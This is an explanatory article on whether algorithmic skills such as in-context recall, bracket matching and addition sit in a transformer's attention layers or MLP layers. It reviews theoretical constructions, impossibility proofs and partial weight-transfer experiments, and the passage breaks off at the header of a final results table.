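# Where algorithmic skills sit in transformers: attention layers or MLP layers

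## Attention layers, MLP layers and three meanings of "where a skill sits"

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, digits or other symbols) and, in most language models, predicts the next one. It is a stack of blocks with the same layout, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the sequence, and the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) transforms the information at each position separately.

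Small transformers can learn simple procedures, such as matching brackets, looking up an item from earlier in the input, sorting a list and adding two numbers. Researchers are studying whether attention layers or MLP layers carry these skills, and the answer could have practical uses. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a better start on several tasks by combining attention layers from one trained model with MLP layers from another. They hope such work will help separate how models learn to reason from how they learn facts. The answer depends on what it means for a layer to carry a skill, and researchers have used at least three meanings.

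### Inside a transformer block

A transformer first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, to get a vector of d numbers. The lookup ignores word order, so *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, adds a second vector that encodes position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier layers have added. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

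An attention layer begins by multiplying the stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j measures how well the two match. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at position i is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once:

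Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Without the division by √dₖ, vectors with many entries would produce large dot products and push the softmax into a region where training makes almost no progress. In a language model, a mask also blocks later positions, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

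A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and an output matrix maps their results back to the stream. The original model had eight heads per layer, each of width 64, and a stream of width 512. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it draws on, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from them. An experimenter can therefore freeze either part and train the other.

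The MLP layer takes the vector x at a single position, expands it, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry and shrinks the result back to the original width:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

An MLP layer uses the same weights at every position. Its input x comes from a single position, so it can add two digits of a sum only after an attention layer has brought them together at that position. Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP, which multiplies two expanded copies of x entry by entry before shrinking the result.

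MLP layers are usually larger than attention layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, count 4d² weights in an attention layer (four square matrices) and 8d² in an MLP layer, whose inner width is usually four times d. The MLP layer therefore holds two thirds of the weights in a block. At d = 512, it has about two million weights and the attention layer has about one million. A gated MLP layer of the same inner width has a third matrix, which raises its share to three quarters.

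A skill need not sit in the attention or MLP layers. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained a two-layer model of width 128 in which the embedding and unembedding matrices made up 40% of the weights, so these matrices offer plenty of room for learning in models this small. A skill could also sit in layer normalisation, which brings the vector at each position to a standard scale and then applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring weights when they analyse a model. Shinnick and colleagues write a model as (E, A, F), for embeddings, attention and MLP layers, with no letter for layer normalisation.

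### The tasks

Researchers like artificial tasks for this work because a short program can generate endless examples and knowledge of the world doesn't help solve them. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first train a model on procedural data, which are meaningless sequences generated from some of these tasks. They use other tasks to test which skills that first phase improved.

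| Task | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| k-Dyck | ( [ { } ] ) | Close every bracket in nested order; k is the number of bracket types |
| Shuffle Dyck | ( [ { ] ) } | Close every bracket, in any order |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 | Store the numbers, drop the latest one at each P, list the rest from the top |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b → 2 | Return the value that followed the final marker earlier on |
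| Forward addition | 39 + 71 = → 110 | Add, with digits in normal order |
| Reversed addition | 9 3 1 7 → 0 1 1 | Add the same numbers, with all digits reversed |
| Sorting | 6 3 5 → 3 5 6 | List the numbers in ascending order |

Some of the Dyck tasks differ more than they seem to. In k-Dyck, the next closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so the model must track the order in which brackets opened. In Shuffle Dyck, a separate count for each bracket type is enough. The name Dyck also covers a different task, in which the models of Zhong and Andreas label a complete string of a single bracket type as balanced or unbalanced.

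Digit order matters because a transformer produces its answer from left to right. In forward addition, the first digit can depend on carries from every column to its right. In 39 + 61 = 100, for example, the leading 1 appears only because 9 + 1 carries into the tens column, where 3 + 6 alone would give 9. Reversed addition starts with the units, so each carry arises just before the column that uses it. Jiang and colleagues used five-digit numbers for forward addition and ten-digit numbers for reversed addition, so their scores on the two are not directly comparable. They also scored each output digit separately, so a model can score fairly well without getting many whole sums right.

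Their other procedural data include copying a sequence (identity), copying it without repeats (set), reversing it, and Rule 110. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton that updates each cell in a row of zeros and ones based on its own value and its two neighbours' values.

### Two senses of recall

Needle-in-a-haystack and a question about the capital of France both test recall, but of different kinds. The haystack task tests in-context recall. Its pairs are new in every input, so the model can't have learned during training that b goes with 2 this time and has to find the answer in the sequence. The capital of France isn't in the question, so the model must have stored it in its weights during training.

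*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of recall. The test of stored associations used 262,144 random pairings of a key with one of 512 values, which a model can only memorise. With the MLP layers frozen at their random starting values, the model still scored 100% on the haystack task with up to 30 pairs in the context, but it memorised only 19% of the random pairings, against 100% for a fully trained model. Part of that drop is because fewer weights were trained, but the model also stored less per trainable weight, 1.13 bits instead of 2.98. The claim that "recall sits in the MLP layers" can therefore be right about stored facts but wrong about items in the context.

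### The older picture: attention moves, MLP layers store

Much of the discussion starts from a division of labour between attention and MLP layers that took shape around 2021. Elhage and colleagues described the attention side, arguing that the basic action of an attention head is to move information from the residual stream at one position to the stream at another. Their best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. They reached this view by studying very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and said they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

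Geva and colleagues noticed that the MLP formula, without the constants b₁ and b₂, resembles a memory lookup. The layer compares x with each "key" in the first matrix, then adds up the corresponding "values" in the second matrix, weighting each value by how well its key matched. (These keys and values are distinct from the ones in attention.) To see what such a memory might contain, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and asked graduate students to inspect the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes" or fragments about television shows. In the upper layers, the values also tended to favour plausible next words. A value's top word matched the word that actually followed the fragment that activated its key most strongly in up to 3.5% of cases,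 which is low but thousands of times the rate expected by chance.

The students found patterns in text and guesses about the next word, but no procedures, so the study gives no direct evidence about where a model keeps its ability to sort or add. The older picture suggests that attention layers might handle in-context recall, which looks like moving information, and that MLP layers might handle the sum of two digits, which looks like a lookup. It gives little guidance on sorting or nested brackets.

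The key-value reading is still in use, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and newer experiments have refined it more than they have overturned it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model assembles a word from its tokens by patching, which means copying a layer's output from one run of the model into another. For pairs of words with the same first token, copying the attention output in Layer 1 closed 1% of the gap between a successful and a failed reconstruction, and copying the MLP output closed 53%. Copying the attention output had little effect because the shared first token made the attention outputs nearly identical. The 53% suggests that the MLP layer does more than store information, since it combines what attention delivers with the token already at that position.

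Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, come closer to the original version. They trained transformers on random strings of 100 bits, which a model can only memorise. In their one-layer models, a simple classifier that saw only the attention output soon reached over 80% accuracy in identifying which of 1,000 new strings the model was processing. With only the MLP output, accuracy was well under 50%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention conveys which string is present and that the MLP layers store the memorised continuations.

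### Three meanings of location

In the transfer sense, a skill sits in a component if that component can pass it on to another model. In the notation of Shinnick and colleagues, the experimenter trains a model (E, A, F) on procedural data, keeps the attention layers A, replaces E and F with random weights, and trains the whole new model on the target task. If it ends up ahead of a model that started from entirely random weights, A carried something useful. The test measures a head start in learning. It does not show what the inherited layers could do beforehand, because they keep changing during the second round of training. A failure is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that attention layers trained on 4-Dyck gave no real help with the haystack task when transferred alone (11.6% accuracy, against 11.3% from a random start), although the complete model from the same training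 reached 98.3%. The benefit may lie in the combination of layers, or in the position embeddings, which attention-only transfer discards.

The ablation sense applies to a trained model. The experimenter removes a component's output, or replaces it with something uninformative, and measures how far performance falls. A large fall shows that the trained model depends on the component, but not that the component does the computation, since a layer that only moves two digits to the right place is as necessary as the layer that adds them.

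In the freezing sense, a skill sits in a component if the model cannot learn the skill without training that component. To test this, the experimenter fixes the component's weights at their random starting values and trains everything else. A frozen layer still computes something, so freezing is a much milder intervention than removal. Dong and colleagues observe that attention weights can shift even when the query and key matrices are frozen, because training changes the residual stream that feeds them. They therefore built a second, stricter variant in which the attention pattern itself is random and identical for every input.

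A single model is enough to show that the three meanings differ. Zhong and Andreas froze all the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer of width 1024 and trained only its embeddings and unembedding. The model reached 100% accuracy on the haystack task, so by the freezing test the skill sits in neither layer type.

Ablation would give a different result. In the input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, a head in the first layer of the trained model links each value to its marker, and a head in the second layer links the final b to the 2. The architecture alone implies that the model could only guess without attention, because attention is the only route between positions in a transformer and the last position would have no access to the 2.

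By the transfer test, the skill again does not sit in attention. The attention weights are still at their random initial values, so a new run that inherited them with fresh embeddings would have no advantage over any other random start. Everything the model learned is in its embeddings, but those embeddings fit one particular set of random layers and would presumably be of little use with another. The result of the freezing test also holds only for a given model size, because the same recipe scored 7.5% at width 16.

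Different tests can also locate memorised material in different layers. Nguyen and colleagues trained a one-layer model on one set of random strings and then on a second set, after which it had lost the first. When they restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance, which suggests that the memorised material is in the MLP layers. But models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn the strings. These findings are compatible because the MLP weights can hold what is particular to each string even if the model cannot retrieve it without attention supplying the preceding bits.

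## What each layer type can compute in theory

MLP layers alone cannot perform in-context recall, no matter how many layers or neurons a model has. Take the haystack input 7 a 3 b 9 c 3, whose answer is b because b followed the earlier 3. In a model without attention layers, the output at the last position can depend only on the token there and on its position. Swapping b and c changes the input to 7 a 3 c 9 b 3 and the answer to c, but the last token is still a 3 in seventh place. The model therefore gives the same output for both inputs and gets at least one of them wrong.

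Attention layers make recall possible. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, including recipes for recall and bracket matching.

### Recall with two attention layers

A transformer can perform recall with an induction head, which uses two attention layers. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that token into a spare part of its residual stream. Position 4 then holds its own token, b, and a copy of the 3 before it. In the second layer, the final 3 provides the query, the copied tokens provide the keys, and each position's own token provides the value.

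| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Matches the final 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | – | no |
| 2 | a | 7 | no |
| 3 | 3 | a | no |
| 4 | b | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 9 | b | no |
| 6 | c | 9 | no |
| 7 | 3 | c | no |

Only position 4 matches, so the head copies b to the last position, and the unembedding turns it into the prediction. The softmax never gives the match all the weight. If the matching key scores 5 and the other six score 0, b receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 6), or 96%. With a score of 10, it receives 99.97%. Longer inputs need higher scores because each extra position takes some of the weight.

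This recipe needs no MLP layers. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two single-head attention layers are enough, and that the first can ignore content while the second ignores position. But a small change to the task can give MLP layers a role. Yang and colleagues describe a variant that returns whichever token has followed the earlier 3s most often. Attention heads count how often each pair of tokens occurs, and an MLP layer compares the counts.

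The induction heads task is hard to solve without a second attention layer. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves this by imagining two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Together they write an input in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits, with a question mark just before the bit Bob wants and another at the end. A correct induction head would output that bit.

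In a one-layer model, the attention output at the last position is a weighted average, so Alice can condense the contribution of all her bits into a few numbers per head without knowing which bit Bob wants. Bob adds the contribution of his own symbols and computes the answer. Since the same message would work for any of the k bits, it must be at least k bits long. The product of the number of heads, the width and the numerical precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the input. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads, constant width and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. The proof allows any function before and after the attention layer, so even an unlimited MLP could not replace the second attention layer.

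*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are still enough when the model must match the last k tokens instead of only the last one.

Small trained models follow the same pattern. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences from the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text, except after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character changed from sequence to sequence. When a trigger reappeared, a two-layer model predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. In the two-layer model, the first head attended to the previous token and the second attended to the character that had followed the trigger earlier, as in the recipe.

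### One type of bracket

Matching brackets of a single type requires only counting. A string is balanced if, reading left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening brackets and the two numbers are equal at the end. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, showed how a transformer can keep this count indirectly, and Yang and colleagues turn their idea into a two-layer construction.

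The embedding gives each opening bracket the value +1 and each closing bracket −1. A head in the first layer gives equal weight to all positions so far, so its output is the nesting depth divided by the position. The MLP layer then computes max(0, −x), which is above zero only if the average x is negative. A head in the second layer averages these error signals. For the string)( the steps are:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
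|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| MLP output | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average MLP output so far | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

The average at the last position is 0, so the string has as many opening as closing brackets. But the error signal is 1/12, so a closing bracket came too early, and the model rejects the string. For (()) the averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 0, the error signal is 0, and the model accepts the string.

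Here the attention layers compute the sums and the MLP layer does the test. The attention weights don't depend on the brackets, which fits Dong and colleagues' finding that models with a random, fixed attention pattern can still learn to label such strings. The same method works for Shuffle Dyck, with one count per bracket type.

The recipe's weakness is that the error signal shrinks as strings get longer. In a string of 100 brackets whose only violation is at position 99, the final signal is 1/(99 × 100), or about 0.0001. With r bits of precision, Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction can handle lengths that grow exponentially with r, so precision is not a serious obstacle in practice. A bigger problem is turning such a small number into a clear yes or no with weights that don't depend on the length.

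Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers on Shuffle Dyck with two bracket types, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and found that the models' internal values correlated strongly with the predicted ratios of depth to position. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, accuracy was 93% for a model without position embeddings and 63% for one with ordinary position embeddings. Counting doesn't require position embeddings, since the mask already keeps each token from attending to later ones.

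### Several types of bracket

Counting open brackets is not enough for k-Dyck, because the next closing bracket depends on their order. It must be `]` after `([` and `)` after `[(`, although both strings contain one open bracket of each type. The most recent unclosed bracket is the last token in `([` but two positions before the last token in `([]`, so a fixed attention pattern cannot always locate it.

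In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) found a two-layer solution for strings whose nesting depth never exceeds a limit D. For example, with D = 3, the depth after each symbol of the string ([()] is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. If a closing bracket comes next, it must be round to match the first symbol.

The first attention layer again computes depth divided by position, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/5. These numbers do not work for matching, because the first three are equal although the depths differ. The true depths would not work as queries and keys either. A query for depth 1 would favour depth 3, because the dot product of 1 and 3 is larger than that of 1 and 1.

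The next step turns each depth into a direction. At a position i with depth d, the MLP layer forms the pair (d/i, (D + 2 − d)/i), using the value 1/i from another head or from the position embedding. Layer normalisation then rescales the pair to a standard length, which cancels the factor of 1/i. With D = 3, for example, a depth of 1 always gives the direction (1, 4) and a depth of 2 gives (2, 3). Two of these vectors have the highest possible dot product only if their depths are equal.

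In the second layer, each position attends to the latest opening bracket of the same depth. For the final ], which has depth 1, this is the ( at the start. An MLP layer then reads off that bracket's type and allows ) as the next symbol, along with any opening bracket, since the depth is still below the limit. Neither layer type is enough alone in this construction. Attention layers do the counting and find the relevant bracket, while MLP layers convert the results and determine which symbols can come next. The method also fails without layer normalisation between them.

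Yao and colleagues assume a position embedding that contains the fraction i/n, where i is the token's position and n is the input length, and a precision that grows with the logarithm of n. The choice of position embedding also affected how well trained models performed. With eight bracket types and nesting up to depth 10, models with at least two layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on inputs of up to 700 tokens, whichever position embedding they used. On inputs of 700 to 1,400 tokens, only models that received the position as a single, steadily growing number stayed near perfect.

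A year earlier, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had trained two-layer models on strings of up to 50 brackets and found much the same search in the second layer, where each closing bracket attended almost entirely to the last bracket still open. This happened only when they put a start symbol before each string, which gave the head somewhere to attend when no bracket was open. On 2-Dyck strings of 76 to 100 brackets, models with the start symbol got every position right in 93% of strings, compared with 15% for models without it. At 102 to 126 brackets, the figure fell to 59% with the start symbol, and models without it failed almost completely.

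### Limits that no MLP can lift

The best-known negative result can seem to conflict with these successes. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers with hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position, cannot recognise Dyck languages, even with a single bracket type. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the symbols can make every head attend to those symbols. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other symbols, however long the string is. Whether the string is balanced still depends on all of them, so the model will misclassify some sufficiently long strings.

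The proof holds whatever the model computes at each position, so a better MLP layer would not remove the limit. The bracket counter above avoids the limit because its heads average over all positions. Yao and colleagues avoid it while keeping hard attention by limiting the nesting depth to D. Their model has D + 1 layers. In each of the first D, heads find the nearest unmatched bracket on either side, and the MLP layer checks whether the two form a pair. The heads must attend to later tokens, which an ordinary language model can't do.

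Hahn's result for ordinary, soft attention is weaker. Changing one symbol in an input of length n moves the final vector by at most order 1/n. In the bracket counter, for example, flipping one bracket in a string of 100 changes the final average by 0.02. If the rest of the model is smooth, its predictions for two long strings that differ in one bracket are almost the same, even if one requires ) next and the other ]. The model's average prediction loss on 2-Dyck therefore stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount.

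This limits how confident the model can be, but not how often it is right, because even a tiny difference can favour the correct bracket. Hahn notes that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity. The limit on confidence also depends on the smoothness assumption. Layer normalisation can magnify a difference of order 1/n back to a normal size, and Yao and colleagues use this to extend their two-layer construction to brackets nested to any depth, provided the model also receives n as an input. Both of Hahn's results concern a model of fixed size on ever longer strings, so they have little bearing on strings of a few dozen brackets.

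### Attention heads that imitate MLP layers

In the bracket recipes, MLP layers perform the non-linear steps, such as flagging a negative average, but the architecture does not require this. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that a single attention head can reproduce a single MLP neuron with the activation function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). SiLU is smooth and can approximate max(0, x) as closely as desired.

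The proof uses the fact that a softmax over two scores gives the first a weight equal to σ of their difference. The head can attend only to its own position, with a score of 0, and to a constant extra token, with a score of −x, where x is the neuron's input. Its own position therefore gets weight σ(x). The value is x at its own position and 0 at the extra token, so the output is x·σ(x). For x = 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is 1.76.

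A whole MLP layer needs one such head per neuron, so a model the size of the original transformer would need 2,048 heads per layer instead of eight. The heads also need an unusual mask. Huben and Morris can build the mask into the query and key matrices instead, but this adds one entry to the residual stream for every input position, and they warn that such a model would train poorly.

The proof converts a model with MLP layers into an attention-only model that computes the same thing. Nobody would build a model this way, but the proof matters for localisation claims because every skill in the new model sits in attention by definition. The heads that replace the MLP layers still work position by position, since each one combines only its own position with a constant and moves no information between positions. The reverse conversion is impossible because an MLP layer has no access to other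 positions.

If attention heads can imitate MLP layers, an attention-only model can memorise anything that an MLP can. Bietti and colleagues describe a more natural way for attention to store associations. A matrix can hold many pairs of vectors as a sum of products:

W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by u₁ returns v₁, plus some noise if the u vectors overlap. Random vectors with 512 entries overlap by only about 0.04, so the noise can stay small. All the matrices in an attention layer can work this way. When Bietti and colleagues used the same triggers in every sequence, the trained induction head responded only to those triggers, which suggests the attention layer had memorised them.

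Such a memory is linear, so its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. It can't store a separate answer for the combination, because that requires a non-linear step like the one in MLP layers.

### Frozen queries and keys

Attention may not need to learn where to attend. Dong and colleagues state a theorem that, for sequences of a fixed length, a single layer of attention and MLP can approximate any continuous causal function with compact support as closely as desired, even if its query and key matrices stay frozen at random values. "Causal" means that the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, and "compact support" restricts the inputs to a bounded range.

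Each frozen head mixes the positions in a random way that still depends on the input. The idea is that enough heads provide such varied mixtures that the model only has to learn how to combine them. If the attention pattern did not depend on the input, each head's output would be a linear function of the input, and looking up an item is not linear. Dong and colleagues use this to explain why their models with a fixed random pattern failed at recall. The explanation is plausible, but it does not prove that such models cannot do recall, because their MLP layers add non-linear steps.

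The published proof of the theorem also has a gap. It treats a linear combination of random heads as sufficient and the MLP layer as an optional addition. But the first position can attend only to itself, so a head's output there is linear in the input whatever the queries and keys are. Any non-linear function of the first token must therefore come from the MLP layer, and the proof doesn't show how the heads and the MLP layer work together.

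Even if the theorem holds as stated, it sets no limit on the number of heads. Sanford and colleagues' lower bound also applies to frozen layers, so a one-layer model that solves the induction task must grow with the length of its input. The frozen models that Dong and colleagues trained on the haystack task had two layers and formed ordinary induction heads, a far smaller solution than the theorem's.

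### From possible to learned

Proofs of impossibility apply directly to trained models. For example, no training method will teach in-context recall to a model that has only MLP layers. Existence proofs apply much less well, because they show that one set of weights works, and training may find a different working set or none. They also rarely establish how much data or training time a model would need to find those weights.

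A trained model may not learn the construction that theory suggests. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked whether, for each closing bracket inside a balanced stretch, at least one head in the second layer attended most strongly to the last bracket still open. On 2-Dyck strings of 40 to 50 brackets, a length that occurred in training, the models with a start symbol always passed this test. Those without one almost never did, yet their accuracy at that length was also close to perfect. They had learned another of the many possible solutions for Dyck languages, and the difference showed in their accuracy only on longer strings, where they failed.

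## Transferring only attention or only MLP weights in small transformers

In theory, two attention layers are enough for in-context recall, while the known two-layer solution for nested brackets also needs MLP layers. Partial transfer starts a new model with only the attention weights or only the MLP weights of a pretrained one. This can show whether trained models rely on the same types of layers for each task as the theoretical solutions do.

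Shinnick and colleagues presented experiments of this kind at a 2025 workshop on small-scale machine learning, and Jiang and colleagues extended them the following year. On their project page, Jiang and colleagues summarize the results under the heading "Skills localize in specific components". Their full results support this for some kinds of pretraining, but after pretraining on brackets, neither the attention weights nor the MLP weights help much without the rest of the model.

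### Four ways to start a model

The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but have only two layers, four attention heads per layer and a residual stream of width 16. With the usual MLP inner width of 64, the two attention layers together have about 2,000 weights and the two MLP layers about 4,000.

Each model first trains on one kind of procedural data for up to a million steps. The bracket sequences are 128 tokens long. In the stack, identity and set tasks, the inputs draw on 100 symbols. They start at two or four tokens and grow by two whenever the model reaches 99% accuracy, up to 20. Jiang and colleagues added three more tasks of this type: union (merge two sequences and drop repeats), reverse, and delete (remove every copy of a given symbol).

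A new model then starts in one of four ways:

| Start | Embeddings | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | pretrained | pretrained | pretrained |
| Attention only | random | pretrained | random |
| MLP only | random | random | pretrained |
| Baseline | random | random | random |

All the weights are then trained on the target task for 10,000 steps, with 1,000 new examples at each step, or ten million in total. The reported accuracy is measured at the end of this second phase.

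Both papers give means over ten runs with different random seeds. Jiang and colleagues repeat the earlier scores exactly and add three new tasks, so the second paper is not an independent replication. The papers list different learning rates for the bracket pretraining (0.0001 and 0.00005) but identical results, so one of the rates is presumably a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues chose small models so that the scores would not all cluster near the top. On the haystack task with 30 pairs, the baseline reaches 11.3%. Zhong and Andreas got a similar 12.0% from a fully trained model of width 16, but 100% from one of width 1,024. Because the models are narrow, the experiments show what helps a model that would otherwise fail at recall, and a larger model might not need the help.

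### Recall after copying and after brackets

These are the haystack results for all nine kinds of pretraining that Jiang and colleagues tested with partial transfer. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Pretraining | Full transfer | Attention only | MLP only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Dyck | 98.3 ± 1.1 | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 0.5 | +89.3 |
| 16-Dyck Shuffle | 18.6 ± 26.3 | 16.5 ± 10.6 | 8.9 ± 0.9 | +4.5 |
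| Stack | 55.2 ± 39.3 | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 7.1 ± 0.6 | −39.5 |
| Identity | 18.8 ± 14.3 | 99.0 ± 1.7 | 7.0 ± 0.9 | −75.9 |
| Set | 18.9 ± 26.6 | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 8.3 ± 0.7 | −67.0 |
| Union | 9.8 ± 1.1 | 11.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 | +1.2 |
| Reverse | 33.3 ± 22.4 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 7.3 ± 1.2 | −61.3 |
| Delete | 52.6 ± 22.4 | 91.8 ± 3.5 | 8.4 ± 0.8 | −36.3 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 11.6 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 1.0 | +1.5 |
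| Baseline | 11.3 ± 0.4 | | | |

The identity row is the best evidence that the skill sits in the attention layers. Transferring only the roughly 2,000 attention weights from a model trained only to copy sequences raises the new model's score from 11.3% to 99.0%. Transferring the full pretrained model gives only 18.8%, and transferring the MLP layers alone gives 7.0%. Stack, reverse, delete and set follow the same pattern.

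An induction head would explain this. To copy a sequence, a model that has just written c can find c in the input and write whatever follows it, and the haystack task requires the same search. Reversing a sequence requires finding the token before c instead, but a head that records at each position which token came before it is useful for both. Union is a problem for this explanation. It also involves copying symbols in order, and is close to running the set task on two sequences in a row, yet transferring its attention layers brings the new model to only 11.7%. Perhaps the union model made little progress in pretraining. Neither paper gives the input length that each model could handle by the end of pretraining.

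The 4-Dyck row shows the reverse of the identity row. The complete pretrained model is an excellent starting point for recall, but transferring only its attention weights or only its MLP weights doesn't help. Someone who looked only at the partial transfers would wrongly conclude that bracket pretraining taught the model nothing useful for recall.

The last column puts a number on this difference. If attention and MLP layers contributed independently, the gain from transferring everything would equal the sum of the two separate gains. The interaction measures the departure from that sum:

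interaction = full − attention only − MLP only + baseline

For 4-Dyck, the interaction is 98.3 − 11.6 − 8.7 + 11.3 = 89.3 points, so nearly all the benefit depends on transferring the parts together. For identity, it is 18.8 − 99.0 − 7.0 + 11.3 = −75.9 points, so transferring the rest of the pretrained model removes most of the gain from transferring the attention layers alone. The 100% limit on accuracy doesn't explain this negative value, because that would require both parts to help a lot on their own, and the MLP layers alone never help here.

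When discussing full transfer, Shinnick and colleagues suggest that k-Dyck pretraining can give a model a recall ability that set pretraining cannot. Their partial transfers contradict this, since transferring only the attention layers from set pretraining brings the new model to 88.9%. The set model had the ability, or something that quickly turns into it, but transferring the whole model hid it.

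### Embeddings, positions and layer normalisation

Shinnick and colleagues think full transfer fails after identity pretraining because the MLP layers contain mechanisms specific to copying. But full transfer differs from attention-only transfer in the embeddings as well as the MLP layers.

The symbols of the pretraining task have no counterparts in the haystack task, so under full transfer every token embedding starts as the average of the pretrained embeddings. The model cannot tell any two symbols apart until training separates their embeddings. Under partial transfer, each token starts with its own random embedding. This could give attention-only transfer an advantage over full transfer that is unrelated to the MLP layers. However, identical embeddings do not by themselves prevent the model from learning the task, since the 4-Dyck model also starts with them and reaches 98.3%.

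Position embeddings complicate the comparison between brackets and copying. Shinnick and colleagues transfer them only if the pretraining sequences were long enough for the new task. A haystack input with 30 pairs has 61 tokens and the bracket sequences had 128, so the 4-Dyck model keeps its trained position embeddings under full transfer. An identity sequence has at most 41 tokens (20 symbols, a separator and the copy), so the identity model gets random ones. The 89-point interaction for 4-Dyck may therefore come partly or wholly from the position embeddings rather than the MLP layers. Inherited position embeddings aren't necessary for learning the haystack task, since identity attention reaches 99.0% without them, but the 4-Dyck model's attention layers may rely on the ones they were trained with.

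The embeddings, attention layers and MLP layers can each start out pretrained or random, which gives eight combinations, and the papers compare four. Two of the untested combinations would be especially useful. Training from pretrained attention and MLP layers with random embeddings would show whether the MLP layers interfere with the identity transfer, and training from pretrained embeddings and attention with random MLP layers would show whether the 4-Dyck transfer needs pretrained MLP layers.

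Position embeddings may matter even more for arithmetic. Zhong and Andreas tested a model of width 1,024 with frozen random attention and MLP layers. Also freezing the position embeddings barely changed its haystack score (98.5%) but cut its reversed addition score from 100% to 48.5%. In the transfer experiments, the position embeddings train in the second phase, so bad starting values do less harm, but a model of width 16 has much less capacity to compensate for them.

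Neither paper explains how layer normalisation was handled. GPT-2 applies it before every attention and MLP layer. In these models, the two normalisation steps before the attention layers have only 64 parameters in total. The notation (E, A, F) doesn't show whether those parameters are transferred with the attention layers, transferred only in full transfer, or always reinitialised.

The few normalisation parameters can affect performance. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, trained a language model with 60 million parameters on six practical tasks, such as summarising news articles and translating Java into C#. Pretraining on the synthetic set task gave 65% of the improvement from pretraining on ordinary text. Lowering the initial scale of the normalisation steps before attention, without any pretraining, gave 21%. The scale multiplies both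 queries and keys, so halving it divides the attention scores by four and makes the initial attention more even. An experimenter who copied a changed scale along with the attention layers could mistake its effect for learned attention.

### Addition and sorting

Brackets and copying differ in the same way on forward addition (59.1% baseline) and sorting (82.7% baseline). Each cell lists accuracy with full, attention-only and MLP-only transfer, in that order.

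| Pretraining | Addition | Interaction | Sorting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
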